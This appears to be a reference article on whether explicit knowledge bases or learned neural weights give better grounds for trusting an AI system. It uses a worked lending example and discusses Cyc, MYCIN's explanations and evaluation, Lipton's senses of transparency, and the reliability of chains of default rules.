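# Explicit Knowledge and Learned Models as Grounds for Trusting an AI System

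## How does explicit knowledge differ from knowledge learned as weights?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems store knowledge in two main forms. Some store facts, definitions and if-then rules as statements that a person can read, and reason from them to reach answers. Others store knowledge as numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the system's outputs fit a large body of examples. The most prominent AI systems of the 1970s and 1980s used readable rules. Most AI systems now use weights, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The form matters to people who rely on the answers because it affects how well they can find out why the system gave an answer and correct the fault if the reason was a bad one.

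### One lending rule in three forms

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a job and no debts. In a system with a knowledge base, which is its store of explicit facts and rules, the policy is a single line:

> approve if employed and not in debt

A separate program, the inference engine, draws conclusions from the knowledge base. If the knowledge base also holds the facts "Maria: employed" and "Maria: not in debt", the engine matches them to the rule's two conditions and concludes that the lender should approve Maria. The two facts and the rule make up the derivation, the chain that led the engine to its conclusion. Knowledge in this form is an explicit representation, meaning that it consists of separate statements, each of which a person can understand and the system can use in reasoning.

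Arithmetic can do the same job. Let E be 1 for an applicant with a job and 0 for one without, and let D be 1 for an applicant in debt and 0 otherwise. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and gives a "yes" when the total passes a fixed level. This one approves when

```
2E − 2D − 1 > 0
```

The model contains no sentence about lending, but it is easy to read. A job adds 2 to the score, a debt subtracts 2, and the −1 makes the model reject an applicant with neither.

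Now put two more units between the inputs and the answer, and approve when the final score is above 0:

```
h1 = 0.8E + 0.6D
h2 = 0.6E − 0.8D
score = 0.4·h1 + 2.8·h2 − 1
```

Only four kinds of applicant exist, so a complete check is short.

| Job (E) | Debt (D) | 2E − 2D − 1 | h1 | h2 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −1 | refuse |
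| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −3 | refuse |

The scores match the threshold unit's exactly because substituting h1 and h2 into the last formula makes the terms in E add up to 2E and the terms in D add up to −2D.

Neither h1 nor h2 stands for employment or debt alone. A unit that stood for employment alone would have the same value for everyone with a job, but h1 is 0.8 for one applicant with a job and 1.4 for the other. It also rises when an applicant without a job goes into debt. The two applicants in debt have different h1 values too, 1.4 and 0.6. Similarly, h2 is 0.6 and −0.2 for the two applicants with jobs, and −0.2 and −0.8 for the two in debt. Employment and debt each affect both units. This is a distributed representation, in which knowledge is spread over many weights or activations (the values that the units take), and no single weight or activation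 represents a fact. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define it as a many-to-many relationship, for instance between concepts and neurons.

The facts can still be recovered, since 0.8·h1 + 0.6·h2 equals E exactly and 0.6·h1 − 0.8·h2 equals D. With so few cases, a simple cut-off also identifies the applicants with jobs, because they are the only ones for whom h1 is above 0.7. But the network never applies that cut-off, so someone who finds it has found a way to read the network from outside rather than a statement that the network works with.

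### Statements that a program reasons with

The case for explicit knowledge is nearly as old as AI. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed the advice taker, a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. Its main attraction was that "its behavior will be improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making those statements would need to know little about how the program worked inside.

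In John McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The premises include that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk within the home and drive within the county. From 16 such premises, the program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will get him there, without anyone having written a procedure for airport trips. The last line of the deduction is an instruction to walk to the car, which the program carries out.

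He contrasted this with other ways of representing behaviour, such as nerve nets, in which small and interesting changes can't be expressed simply. The lending example supports his point. If the lender stops caring about debt, someone can delete "and not in debt" from the knowledge base, or set one weight to 0 in the threshold unit. In the network with h1 and h2, if the hidden units stay the same, both output weights have to change, from 0.4 to 1.6 and from 2.8 to 1.2, and neither number appears related to debt.

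In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that it belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He objected to what he took to be its general assumption, that a machine with a carelessly specified program could carry out rather difficult tasks. McCarthy had already conceded that he had no complete answer to how the program would pick out its 16 premises from everything in its memory. He thought any intelligence the program might have would lie in that selection, not in the deduction. So a person may be able to read every statement in such a system and still not know whether it will use the right ones.

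Brian Cantwell Smith later generalized the assumption behind such programs into the knowledge representation hypothesis, which he stated in the prologue to his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). Rapaport (2004) reproduces the wording in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. Smith proposed that any machine that behaves intelligently will contain structures that outside observers naturally read as propositions about what the machine knows. However observers interpret them, these structures also "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour. "Formal" here means that the machinery responds to a symbol's shape and not to its meaning. For example, an inference engine can match the word "employed" in a fact to the same word in a rule without any notion of what a job is.

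Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, illustrate the condition about causes with two tiny programs that print the colours of things. The first has a separate print command for each item, such as "It's white" for snow and "It's green" for grass. The second consults a list of facts, including that snow is white, grass is made of vegetation and vegetation is green, along with a rule that a thing has the colour of what it is made of. Both give the same answers for snow, grass and the sky (which both wrongly call yellow). A programmer can read the text of either, but only the second has a knowledge base, because its facts exist apart from the print commands and help to produce the answer. The difference shows when the programs are asked about vegetation, as the second prints "It's green" and the first prints "Beats me".

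A knowledge base also implies more than it contains, so someone could read all of it and still not know everything the system will conclude. Brachman and Levesque give the example of three stacked blocks. The top one is green, the bottom one is not, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. A green block must be directly on top of one that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it rests on the bottom block, which isn't; if the middle block isn't green, the green top block rests on it. This conclusion is not among the stored facts, and the proof doesn't determine which of the two pairs makes it true.

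### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a larger version of the lending network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes input units that receive the data, hidden units such as h1 and h2 in the middle, and output units that carry the result. Each unit adds up the weighted values it receives and usually adjusts the sum, for example by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. The lending network omits this adjustment, so one line of algebra reduces it to the threshold unit. Networks in actual use generally do not reduce this way.

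A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights of such a network. In the most common method, backpropagation, the weights start at random values. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats this, typically hundreds of thousands of times or more.

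A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. When it produces the sentence "grass is green because it is vegetation", it generates the sentence from its weights, no single one of which is about grass, even though the sentence looks just like an entry in a knowledge base. Any reasons the model gives for its answer are generated in the same way.

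Distributed storage also changes what it means for a system to have a fact. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes a general mechanism, though it was written about far smaller networks. A network stores a new item by changing many weights very slightly, and each weight helps to store many items. This helps the network generalise. If it is trained on the fact that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like them rises too, because the activity patterns for the two apes overlap. A knowledge base would need a rule about apes to do the same. But Hinton and colleagues find "no sharp distinction between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction" in such a network, because a pattern from its training and a pattern it pieces together from several others are stable for the same kind of reason. A knowledge base does have a sharp distinction,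 since a statement is either stored in it or not, even if the statement is false.

Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* allows for higher-level descriptions of a trained network as following a rule. In its account, the network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once at the lower level, so its performance will typically depart from the rule somewhere. The lending network is unusual because the rule describes it perfectly, even though the rule appears nowhere in it. For a large network, "it applies the lender's policy" is a summary, and the exceptions to it may be the cases that matter.

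Smith's hypothesis was about any intelligent process, and language models are a difficult case for it because they do much that looks knowledgeable, although no one put propositions into them. Training may build structures inside them that would meet his two conditions. Mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to find the computations inside trained networks, bears on that question. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, judges an operational description of a deep network too opaque for people to decipher. He also calls the binary code that runs a robot too coarse and opaque to explain what the robot is doing. A knowledge base is also only bits at the lowest level, but it counts as explicit because, at a higher level, people can read its statements and the system uses them.

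### Written or learned is a separate question

"Explicit" and "distributed" describe the form knowledge takes, not where it came from, although people discussing AI often use them to mean "hand-written" and "learned". The lending network, for example, is distributed even though someone chose its weights, 0.8 and 0.6, instead of training it.

| | Explicit | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by people** | The lending rule; MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s; Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge | The lending network with h1 and h2 |
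| **Learned from data** | Decision trees | Trained neural networks, including large language models |

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question or to a verdict. An algorithm chooses the questions and the cut-offs by looking for those that best sort past cases. The result is nonetheless readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a node that means "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A lender with records of ten thousand old loans might get a tree that asks first about a job and then about debt, and each path through it would be an if-then rule that no person wrote. A small tree like this is an interpretable model, one whose whole working a person can follow without a second model to explain it. (Whether readable models that come from data have to give up accuracy is a matter of dispute.)

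The threshold unit does not fit the table well. It contains no proposition, but each of its inputs stands for one fact and has one weight. Hinton and colleagues use the term "local representation" for a scheme with one unit per thing, and such a scheme is about as close to explicit knowledge as numbers alone can be.

They also warn about the cell that holds written but distributed knowledge. A person who has set all of a network's connections by hand will easily believe that they understand its behaviour. If that behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, their understanding "can often be illusory".

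### Three senses of transparency

Zachary Lipton's paper mainly criticizes loose claims about which models people can understand, and it distinguishes three possible meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person could use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model (a weighted sum, like the one inside the threshold unit), one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning comes with no guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem.

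The lending network is simulatable, since anyone can work through it with a pencil, but it is not decomposable, since h1 has no intuitive explanation. A knowledge base of a hundred thousand rules could be decomposable but not simulatable, because every rule could be clear while the whole was too large for anyone to work through. Lipton therefore denies that rule-based systems, linear models or decision trees are inherently interpretable. An unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

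Even in a perfectly decomposable model, where each part has a clear meaning, a reader can misinterpret a part. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system, so reading the weight as a fact about vaccines would be a mistake. Algorithmic transparency doesn't apply to a rule that a person typed in. The nearest equivalent for such a rule is provenance, the record of where it came from.

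### Credibility and justified trust

Lipton is just as sceptical about "trust", which papers often give as the reason for wanting interpretable models. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already justifies it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, people may feel at ease with a model they understand even when the understanding serves no purpose. He also considers trust as willingness to hand over control. In that sense, it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many, because a model that fails where people would have succeeded still needs human supervision.

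Credibility is how believable a system appears to its users, whether or not it deserves belief. Justified trust is reliance supported by good evidence that the system will do what people rely on it to do. Brachman and Levesque touch on the gap between credibility and justified trust when they warn that describing programs in terms of beliefs and goals can fool users into thinking a system knows more than it does.

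The lending example can show each without the other. Suppose a program prints "Refused because the applicant is in debt" after every refusal. The message is fluent and specific, but it is false for an applicant who has no job and no debts. Users who see only the message may well believe it. The network with h1 and h2 prints only a number, which would reassure nobody, but the table of four cases proves that it carries out the lender's policy for every possible applicant. The proof covers only whether the network follows the policy. Neither the rule nor the weights can establish whether people with jobs and no debts actually repay.

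A complete check was possible because there were only two yes-or-no facts. Thirty would give more than a billion combinations, and checking one per second would take 34 years. A lender with a system that size has to test a sample, read what the system contains, or do both. How much the reading can add depends on the form of the knowledge.

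## Why would explicit knowledge make a system more trustworthy?

The fullest case for trusting explicit knowledge comes from Cyc, the longest attempt to build it. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand in formal logic, including facts such as that people who die stay dead, and led it until his death in 2023. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) sets out what he thought the project had achieved. His co-author Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit reasoning, called himself the junior partner on the paper.

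Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a general AI system should have before people trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. Many are kinds of reasoning, such as analogy, or basic competence, such as answering fast enough. The first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get increasingly basic knowledge until the answers reach first principles or facts that the system took as given. The system should also know the provenance of everything it used. Lenat and Marcus admit that people rarely hold each other to this standard, though they expect it in science and in important decisions about a family's health or money.

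Another requirement is defeasibility, meaning that conclusions stay open to revision. Most of what a system learns is true only by default, so it has to revise its earlier answers in light of new information and, in some critical uses, tell people that it has done so. It should also track the limits of its knowledge and not offer a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer. Everyone the system affects should be able to inspect the ethical principles it follows. These principles will vary between groups and change over time, but Lenat and Marcus think the right to inspect them is one of the few things that should never change.

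The sixteen do not include a measured rate of correct answers. The argument is instead that if people have checked the premises and the engine combines them validly, an answer is as good as its premises, which anyone can inspect. Explaining the answer also takes little extra work, because the engine has to assemble the derivation to answer at all. Cyc keeps a complete trace of every argument it finds. Its knowledge base also records who added each assertion, when, and where the information came from, according to *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), which describes a different system but compares it with Cyc.

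### A daughter's first step

To show how a logical system reaches an everyday conclusion, Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

The engine first needs the situation in logic. Call the parent p and the daughter d. The description states that d is p's daughter, that p sees an event in which d walks, and that no earlier event exists in which d walked. (The last clause is what "first" amounts to.) The engine also needs some common sense, which the paper supplies as six rules. One of them is that people love their children:

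```
(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", so this line covers all parents and all their children. The table below gives the other rules in words. The paper states only the first two steps, and the remaining rows are one way to complete the chain.

| Step | What the engine combines | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daughters are children; people love their children | People love their daughters |
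| 2 | Step 1; d is p's daughter | p loves d |
| 3 | Someone who sees an event knows who did what; p sees d walk | p knows that d is walking |
| 4 | A first step is a significant accomplishment; d has never walked before | d has accomplished something significant |
| 5 | Steps 2 to 4; learning of a loved one's accomplishment makes people happy | p is happy |
| 6 | People smile when something makes them happy | p is smiling |

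The engine searches for such a chain by contradiction. It adds the statement that p is not smiling and keeps combining statements until two of them conflict. Since it takes the situation and the six rules as true, the added statement must be false.

Someone who doubts the answer can now identify the line they doubt. They may also notice a missing step, which a bare "yes" would have hidden. By seeing the event, p learns who is walking, but no rule establishes that p knows the child is walking for the first time. A parent who thinks the child walked at nursery yesterday has less reason to smile. On a strict reading, the argument needs one more rule.

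### Having reasons and taking advice

Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque argue in *Machines like Us* (2022) that a machine must have reasons for what it does and be able to accept advice before anyone lets it act alone. They think both depend on common sense, which they define as the ability to make good use of ordinary knowledge from experience in pursuing ordinary goals.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car is on its way to collect groceries when a traffic light sticks on red. The car drives better than its owner, yet it waits indefinitely because it has no way to work out why the light hasn't changed. Kautz's review, also titled *Machines Like Us* (2023), describes two explanations a better car might find. If the light is broken, the car can turn round and cross at the next junction. If it's 4 July and a marching band is approaching, the street is probably closed for a parade,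 so the car needs a route that avoids it, or a different shop. What the car should do depends on the reason it finds. A passenger who knows about the parade could also just tell the car, as McCarthy wanted people to be able to do with his advice taker.

In TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Levesque adds that the right principles have to guide what a system does. It is not enough for the system to know them and recite them on request. This is Smith's condition about causes again. A car fails it if its memory contains a sensible rule about stuck lights but its driving program never consults the rule.

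Cyc doesn't satisfy Brachman and Levesque either. One of Lenat's showpieces was a set of inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*, and in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) they call the system behind it "just a fancy calculator". A person chose the question and narrowed the task, and the system had no goals of its own that the conclusion could serve. They think having millions of commonsense facts is very different from using the right ones at the right moment. McCarthy had seen the same difficulty in his advice taker. Brachman and Levesque's own remedy hasn't been tested on a large scale, and Brachman told TechTalks, in *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem*, that it is a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

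### The price of an expressive language

A knowledge base can only support good reasons if its language can express them. Every Swede has a king and every Swede has a mother, but all Swedes share the king and they don't all share the mother. Logic marks the difference by the order of its quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every":

- There is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
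- For every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother.

A knowledge graph, which stores simple links such as "Anna, mother of, Maria", cannot state either of these as a general truth. Lenat and Marcus want a language that can express far more, including what Ukraine hopes that the United States believes that Putin plans to do.

Inference gets harder as the language gets more expressive. With thirty yes-or-no facts and no quantifiers, a program can in principle check every combination. Once the language has quantifiers and relations, no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from its premises, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936. In practice, inference becomes too slow long before that limit matters. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from what Cyc already contains could generate tens of billions of new conclusions. Most builders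 of explicit systems therefore settle for a less expressive language that allows faster inference.

Lenat's team kept the rich language, CycL, but moved most of the reasoning out of it. Every assertion in Cyc has a readable version in CycL. Cyc also stores much of the same knowledge in other forms, each suited to a specialised reasoner. One reasoner solves sets of linear equations and another balances chemical equations. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of "located in" links. Cyc has a reasoner that can look up the answer in one step because it has already computed where all such links lead. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. The most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem goes first, then the next takes over, until they solve it or run out of time.

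Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. In a footnote, Lenat says that his team quietly switched it off about a decade earlier, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

This was sensible engineering, but it weakens the argument for readability. A person could read every relevant premise in CycL and still not know whether Cyc will draw the conclusion, because that depends on whether someone has written a suitable reasoner. Cyc may find no argument for a claim even when one exists. The stored copies also have to agree with the CycL versions, and a person can't tell whether they do by reading the CycL.

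By Lenat and Marcus's figures, writing Cyc's knowledge base took four decades, about 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. General rules greatly reduced the work. For example, Cyc has to be able to infer that Bullwinkle the moose is not Mickey Mouse. The team could have written a separate rule for every pair of kinds of living things, which would have taken about a hundred million rules for the 10,000 most common kinds. Instead, they linked Cyc to the Linnaean classification and wrote a single rule so that, by default, Cyc treats two groups as not overlapping unless one falls under the other.

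### Ten steps at 95 per cent

Almost all of these assertions hold only by default, and a valid derivation from default rules does not guarantee its conclusion. Validity means that the conclusion is true if the premises are. If each of n steps has a probability r of holding in the case at hand, and the steps fail independently, the probability that all of them hold is

```
r × r × … × r = rⁿ
```

Ten steps at 95% give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

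| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

The last column matters because Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. Some steps carry no risk. A daughter is a child by definition, so the smiling example relies on five default rules rather than six. If each rule held 95% of the time, the chance that all five held would be 77%. Lenat and Marcus describe the conclusion as extremely likely but don't attach numbers to the rules. To reach even 95%, each rule would have to hold about 99% of the time.

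Independence is also only an assumption. Ten steps that each hold 95% of the time could all hold together as often as 95% of the time, if the same few unusual families are exceptions to every rule, or as rarely as 50%, if the exceptions never overlap. And a conclusion can be true even though the argument for it fails, since a parent may be smiling about something else.

Cyc collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and ranks them. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc prefers the argument that he speaks Basque, because it is more specific. But suppose Fred's wife comes from Seville. Living in Vitoria and having a wife from Seville support opposite conclusions, and neither is more specific, so someone has to supply another rule for preferring one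 argument.

Kautz thinks this problem defeated earlier attempts to handle uncertainty with defaults. Without numerical probabilities, a system needs explicit rules to choose between every pair of competing explanations under every condition, and the number of rules becomes astronomical. His objection to default rules doesn't extend to all readable rules. He favours Bayesian networks, which are still a form of explicit knowledge because they represent probabilities in a graph. A derivation still helps because it shows a user how many uncertain steps an answer depends on, but the user can't turn that count into a degree of confidence without some idea of r.

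### Can logic and a language model check each other?

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually-true steps can lead to errors. They suggest using logic and language models as sanity checks on each other. People should be suspicious if a language model predicts something for which no logical argument exists, and equally suspicious if a logical system deduces something that almost never appears in human writing.

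Agreement between a language model and a logical system can make an answer much more reliable. Suppose each gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and they make their mistakes independently. They will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 81 cases out of 82, or about 99%. They disagree on the other 18% of questions, which a person has to check. Agreement helps much less if the logical system is right only 60% of the time, like the ten-step chain. It then raises confidence in the language model's answer from 90% to just 93%, and the two disagree on 42% of questions.

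Cyc and language models may not make independent mistakes, though. Cyc's staff found many of its rules by taking pieces of text and asking what the writer had assumed readers would know. Language models also learn from text. Both are likely to have picked up that parents love their children, so both could be wrong about a family where the parents don't.

The two warning signs would also produce false alarms. With its general prover off, Cyc will fail to find arguments for many things that follow from what it contains. Rarity in human writing is an even odder ground for suspicion, because it would flag much of what Cyc was built to supply. Lenat and Marcus say elsewhere in the paper that people rarely bother to write down the most basic common sense, such as their belief that cats can breathe.

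A derivation is more useful as a check when someone can test its middle steps. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took very noisy statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases and looked for a causal chain that could explain each one. Lenat and Marcus describe a chain that runs from a mutation, through a protein and a reaction, to early osteoporosis. One of its middle steps implies that the patient will have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers can look up in the patient database. The correlation alone would have given them no reason to do so. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of the chains passed such tests.

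### Who has examined Cyc?

Most claims about how well Cyc works come from Lenat and his company, Cycorp. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a 2015 complaint by Marcus himself and the computer scientist Ernest Davis that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, explained why Cyc would be difficult to evaluate. Unlike a translation program, Cyc has no single task to test it on. Newcomers find it hard to use, so evaluators would need Cycorp's cooperation. The easiest thing to measure is the share of its assertions that are true, which Davis presumed to be close to 100% because people had written them by hand. He wanted to know how much of common sense Cyc covers, and whether its inference engine can reach the right conclusion in a reasonable time without favoring a wrong one. There were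 too few published examples to answer either question.

Even the presumption of accuracy is worth checking. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules. Spread over 2,000 person-years, that is 15,000 per person each year, or one every eight minutes of the working day if nobody did anything else. Lenat and Marcus say that each rule was checked by hand for correctness, generality and context. Software helped the staff with some of this, but the pace left little time to reconsider a rule.

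Cyc did take part in one demanding outside test, which UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* (2004) describes from a rival team's point of view. Paul Allen's company Vulcan gave three teams four months to encode about 70 pages of college chemistry, then set an exam of questions they had never seen. Three chemists marked the answers and the explanations. UT-Austin's team did best, and its score was high enough to earn credit at some leading universities.

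Cycorp's system came third on correct answers, though not by much. The markers rarely found errors in its explanations, but complained that the important chemistry was buried among trivial steps. Some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. Cyc's huge store of common-sense knowledge gave it no obvious advantage on the part of the exam that required a little common sense. The teams translated the questions into formal language themselves, so the exam didn't test whether any system could read. This evidence is more than twenty years old and suggests that Cyc could reason competently in a narrow subject.

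Cyc has also had paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that sought its help. Davis reasoned that customers who had paid the bills for 30 years must be fairly satisfied, but he couldn't say what their satisfaction meant without knowing how they used Cyc. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram recalls that Lenat promised him access to Cyc several times but never provided it. Lenat eventually told him he was worried Wolfram would think the system was "bogus".

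Even a readable explicit representation gives the public no grounds for trust if its owner keeps it private. That is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to be trusted because people can inspect it. Marcus, who admired the project and considered it neither a success nor a failure, thought its proprietary status was the biggest problem from an academic point of view. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) proposes a new shared resource of this kind and lists how to evaluate one among its open questions.

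### The complaints of 2023

Lenat and Marcus contrast Cyc with the chatbots of their day. ChatGPT had invented a journal article to support a medical answer. It also told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. GPT-3 translated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date into CycL. The translation looked amazing at first, but the formula wrongly represented the date as the thing that did the touching.

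These failures occurred in particular products, and several generations of models have appeared since, so they are not evidence of how often models make such mistakes in late 2026. Measuring that would take new tests. Even at the time, Wolfram suspected that language models could already generate a great many of the statements in Cyc, while Marcus thought their apparent common sense was sometimes an illusion that depended on the wording of the question.

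Better answers would not remove the complaint about explanation. A language model that got all of those questions right would still produce its answers from weights, with no derivation and no record of where each piece of knowledge came from. If it has a search tool, it can cite a document, and a reader can check whether the document supports the answer. But the citation doesn't establish that the document led the model to that answer.

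## How well did rule-based systems explain their conclusions?

MYCIN, a medical expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s, could show doctors the rules behind its advice. It was designed to help them choose antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. It is a good test case for explicit explanation because outside specialists judged its advice blind, and a member of the team later worked out what its explanations lacked.

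### From a goal to a question

Most of MYCIN's medical judgement was in if-then rules. Apart from a minor second conclusion, Rule 037 amounts to this:

> If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

"Gram-negative" is a result of a staining test, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

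MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, which means that it started from what it wanted to find out. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If a condition depended on something it hadn't established, that became a new goal with rules of its own. When no rule could settle a goal, MYCIN asked the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example that runs like this:

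```
Goal: identity of the organism
  Rule 003 needs the organism's family
    Goal: family of the organism
      Rule 037 needs to know where the patient caught it
        Goal: did the patient catch it in hospital?
          No rule settles this, so ask the doctor (question 15)
```

The program saved this tree as it worked, and the doctor could use two commands to get explanations from it. One of them, WHY, moved up the tree. If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering question 15, MYCIN printed Rule 037, separating the three conditions it had already established from the one it had not. A second WHY moved up to Rule 003, which used the organism's family to work out its identity.

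The HOW command traced a conclusion back down to the rules and answers behind it. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027, which supported that conclusion with a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, that the organism couldn't grow in oxygen, with 0.2. When the doctor asked about the staining result, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

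Doctors could also use the record to find out why MYCIN had *not* asked something. In one meningitis consultation, the doctor answered that the patient was not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. From this, MYCIN used one rule to conclude that the patient was not immunosuppressed and another to conclude that the patient had not received corticosteroids, both with complete certainty. It therefore never asked about steroids, and it rejected a rule that would have pointed to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. By questioning the program afterwards, the doctor could trace both results back to that single answer. If the patient was in fact taking steroids, the doctor would know where the consultation had gone wrong.

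These explanations were faithful largely because the explanation program translated the same rules that the inference engine ran. It used a template for each of the 60 building blocks of the rule language, so the English could not diverge from the rules. The program did not read the engine's own code, however. Scott and colleagues wrote their understanding of how the engine worked into the explanation routines, so a later change to the engine could have made those routines wrong.

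### Ten patients and eight judges

A faithful explanation doesn't establish that the advice is good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis who had already been treated at a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.

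Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN each prescribed treatment from the same written case summaries. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They didn't know who had written which prescription, or that one prescriber was a computer. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

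| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
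| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and eighty ratings of the same ten cases are weaker evidence than ratings of eighty different cases. The study's overall significance test shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is unsurprising given the student's score, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The safest reading is therefore that MYCIN chose drugs for difficult meningitis cases about as well as specialists did. Yu and colleagues mention further tests on several hundred cases but give no figures for them.

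Many of the unacceptable ratings reflected disagreement among the judges. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice. The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable organism either, partly because they prescribed more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

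The judges saw only prescriptions, so the study evaluated MYCIN's choice of drugs, not its explanations. A system with no readable rules could have received the same score.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which told the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. He understood all the words but not why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and began to wonder how the program could understand a rule that he didn't.

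Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, sets out the missing reasons:

1. The drug binds to minerals and settles in a child's growing bones.
2. This permanently discolours the teeth.
3. Blackened teeth are an undesirable change to the body, with social consequences for the child.
4. Doctors should therefore avoid the drug.

MYCIN's rule contained only the age limit and the instruction. If a doctor asked why the patient's age mattered, the program could only show the rule. If the doctor asked again, it would move up its tree of goals towards choosing a treatment, without explaining the effect on teeth.

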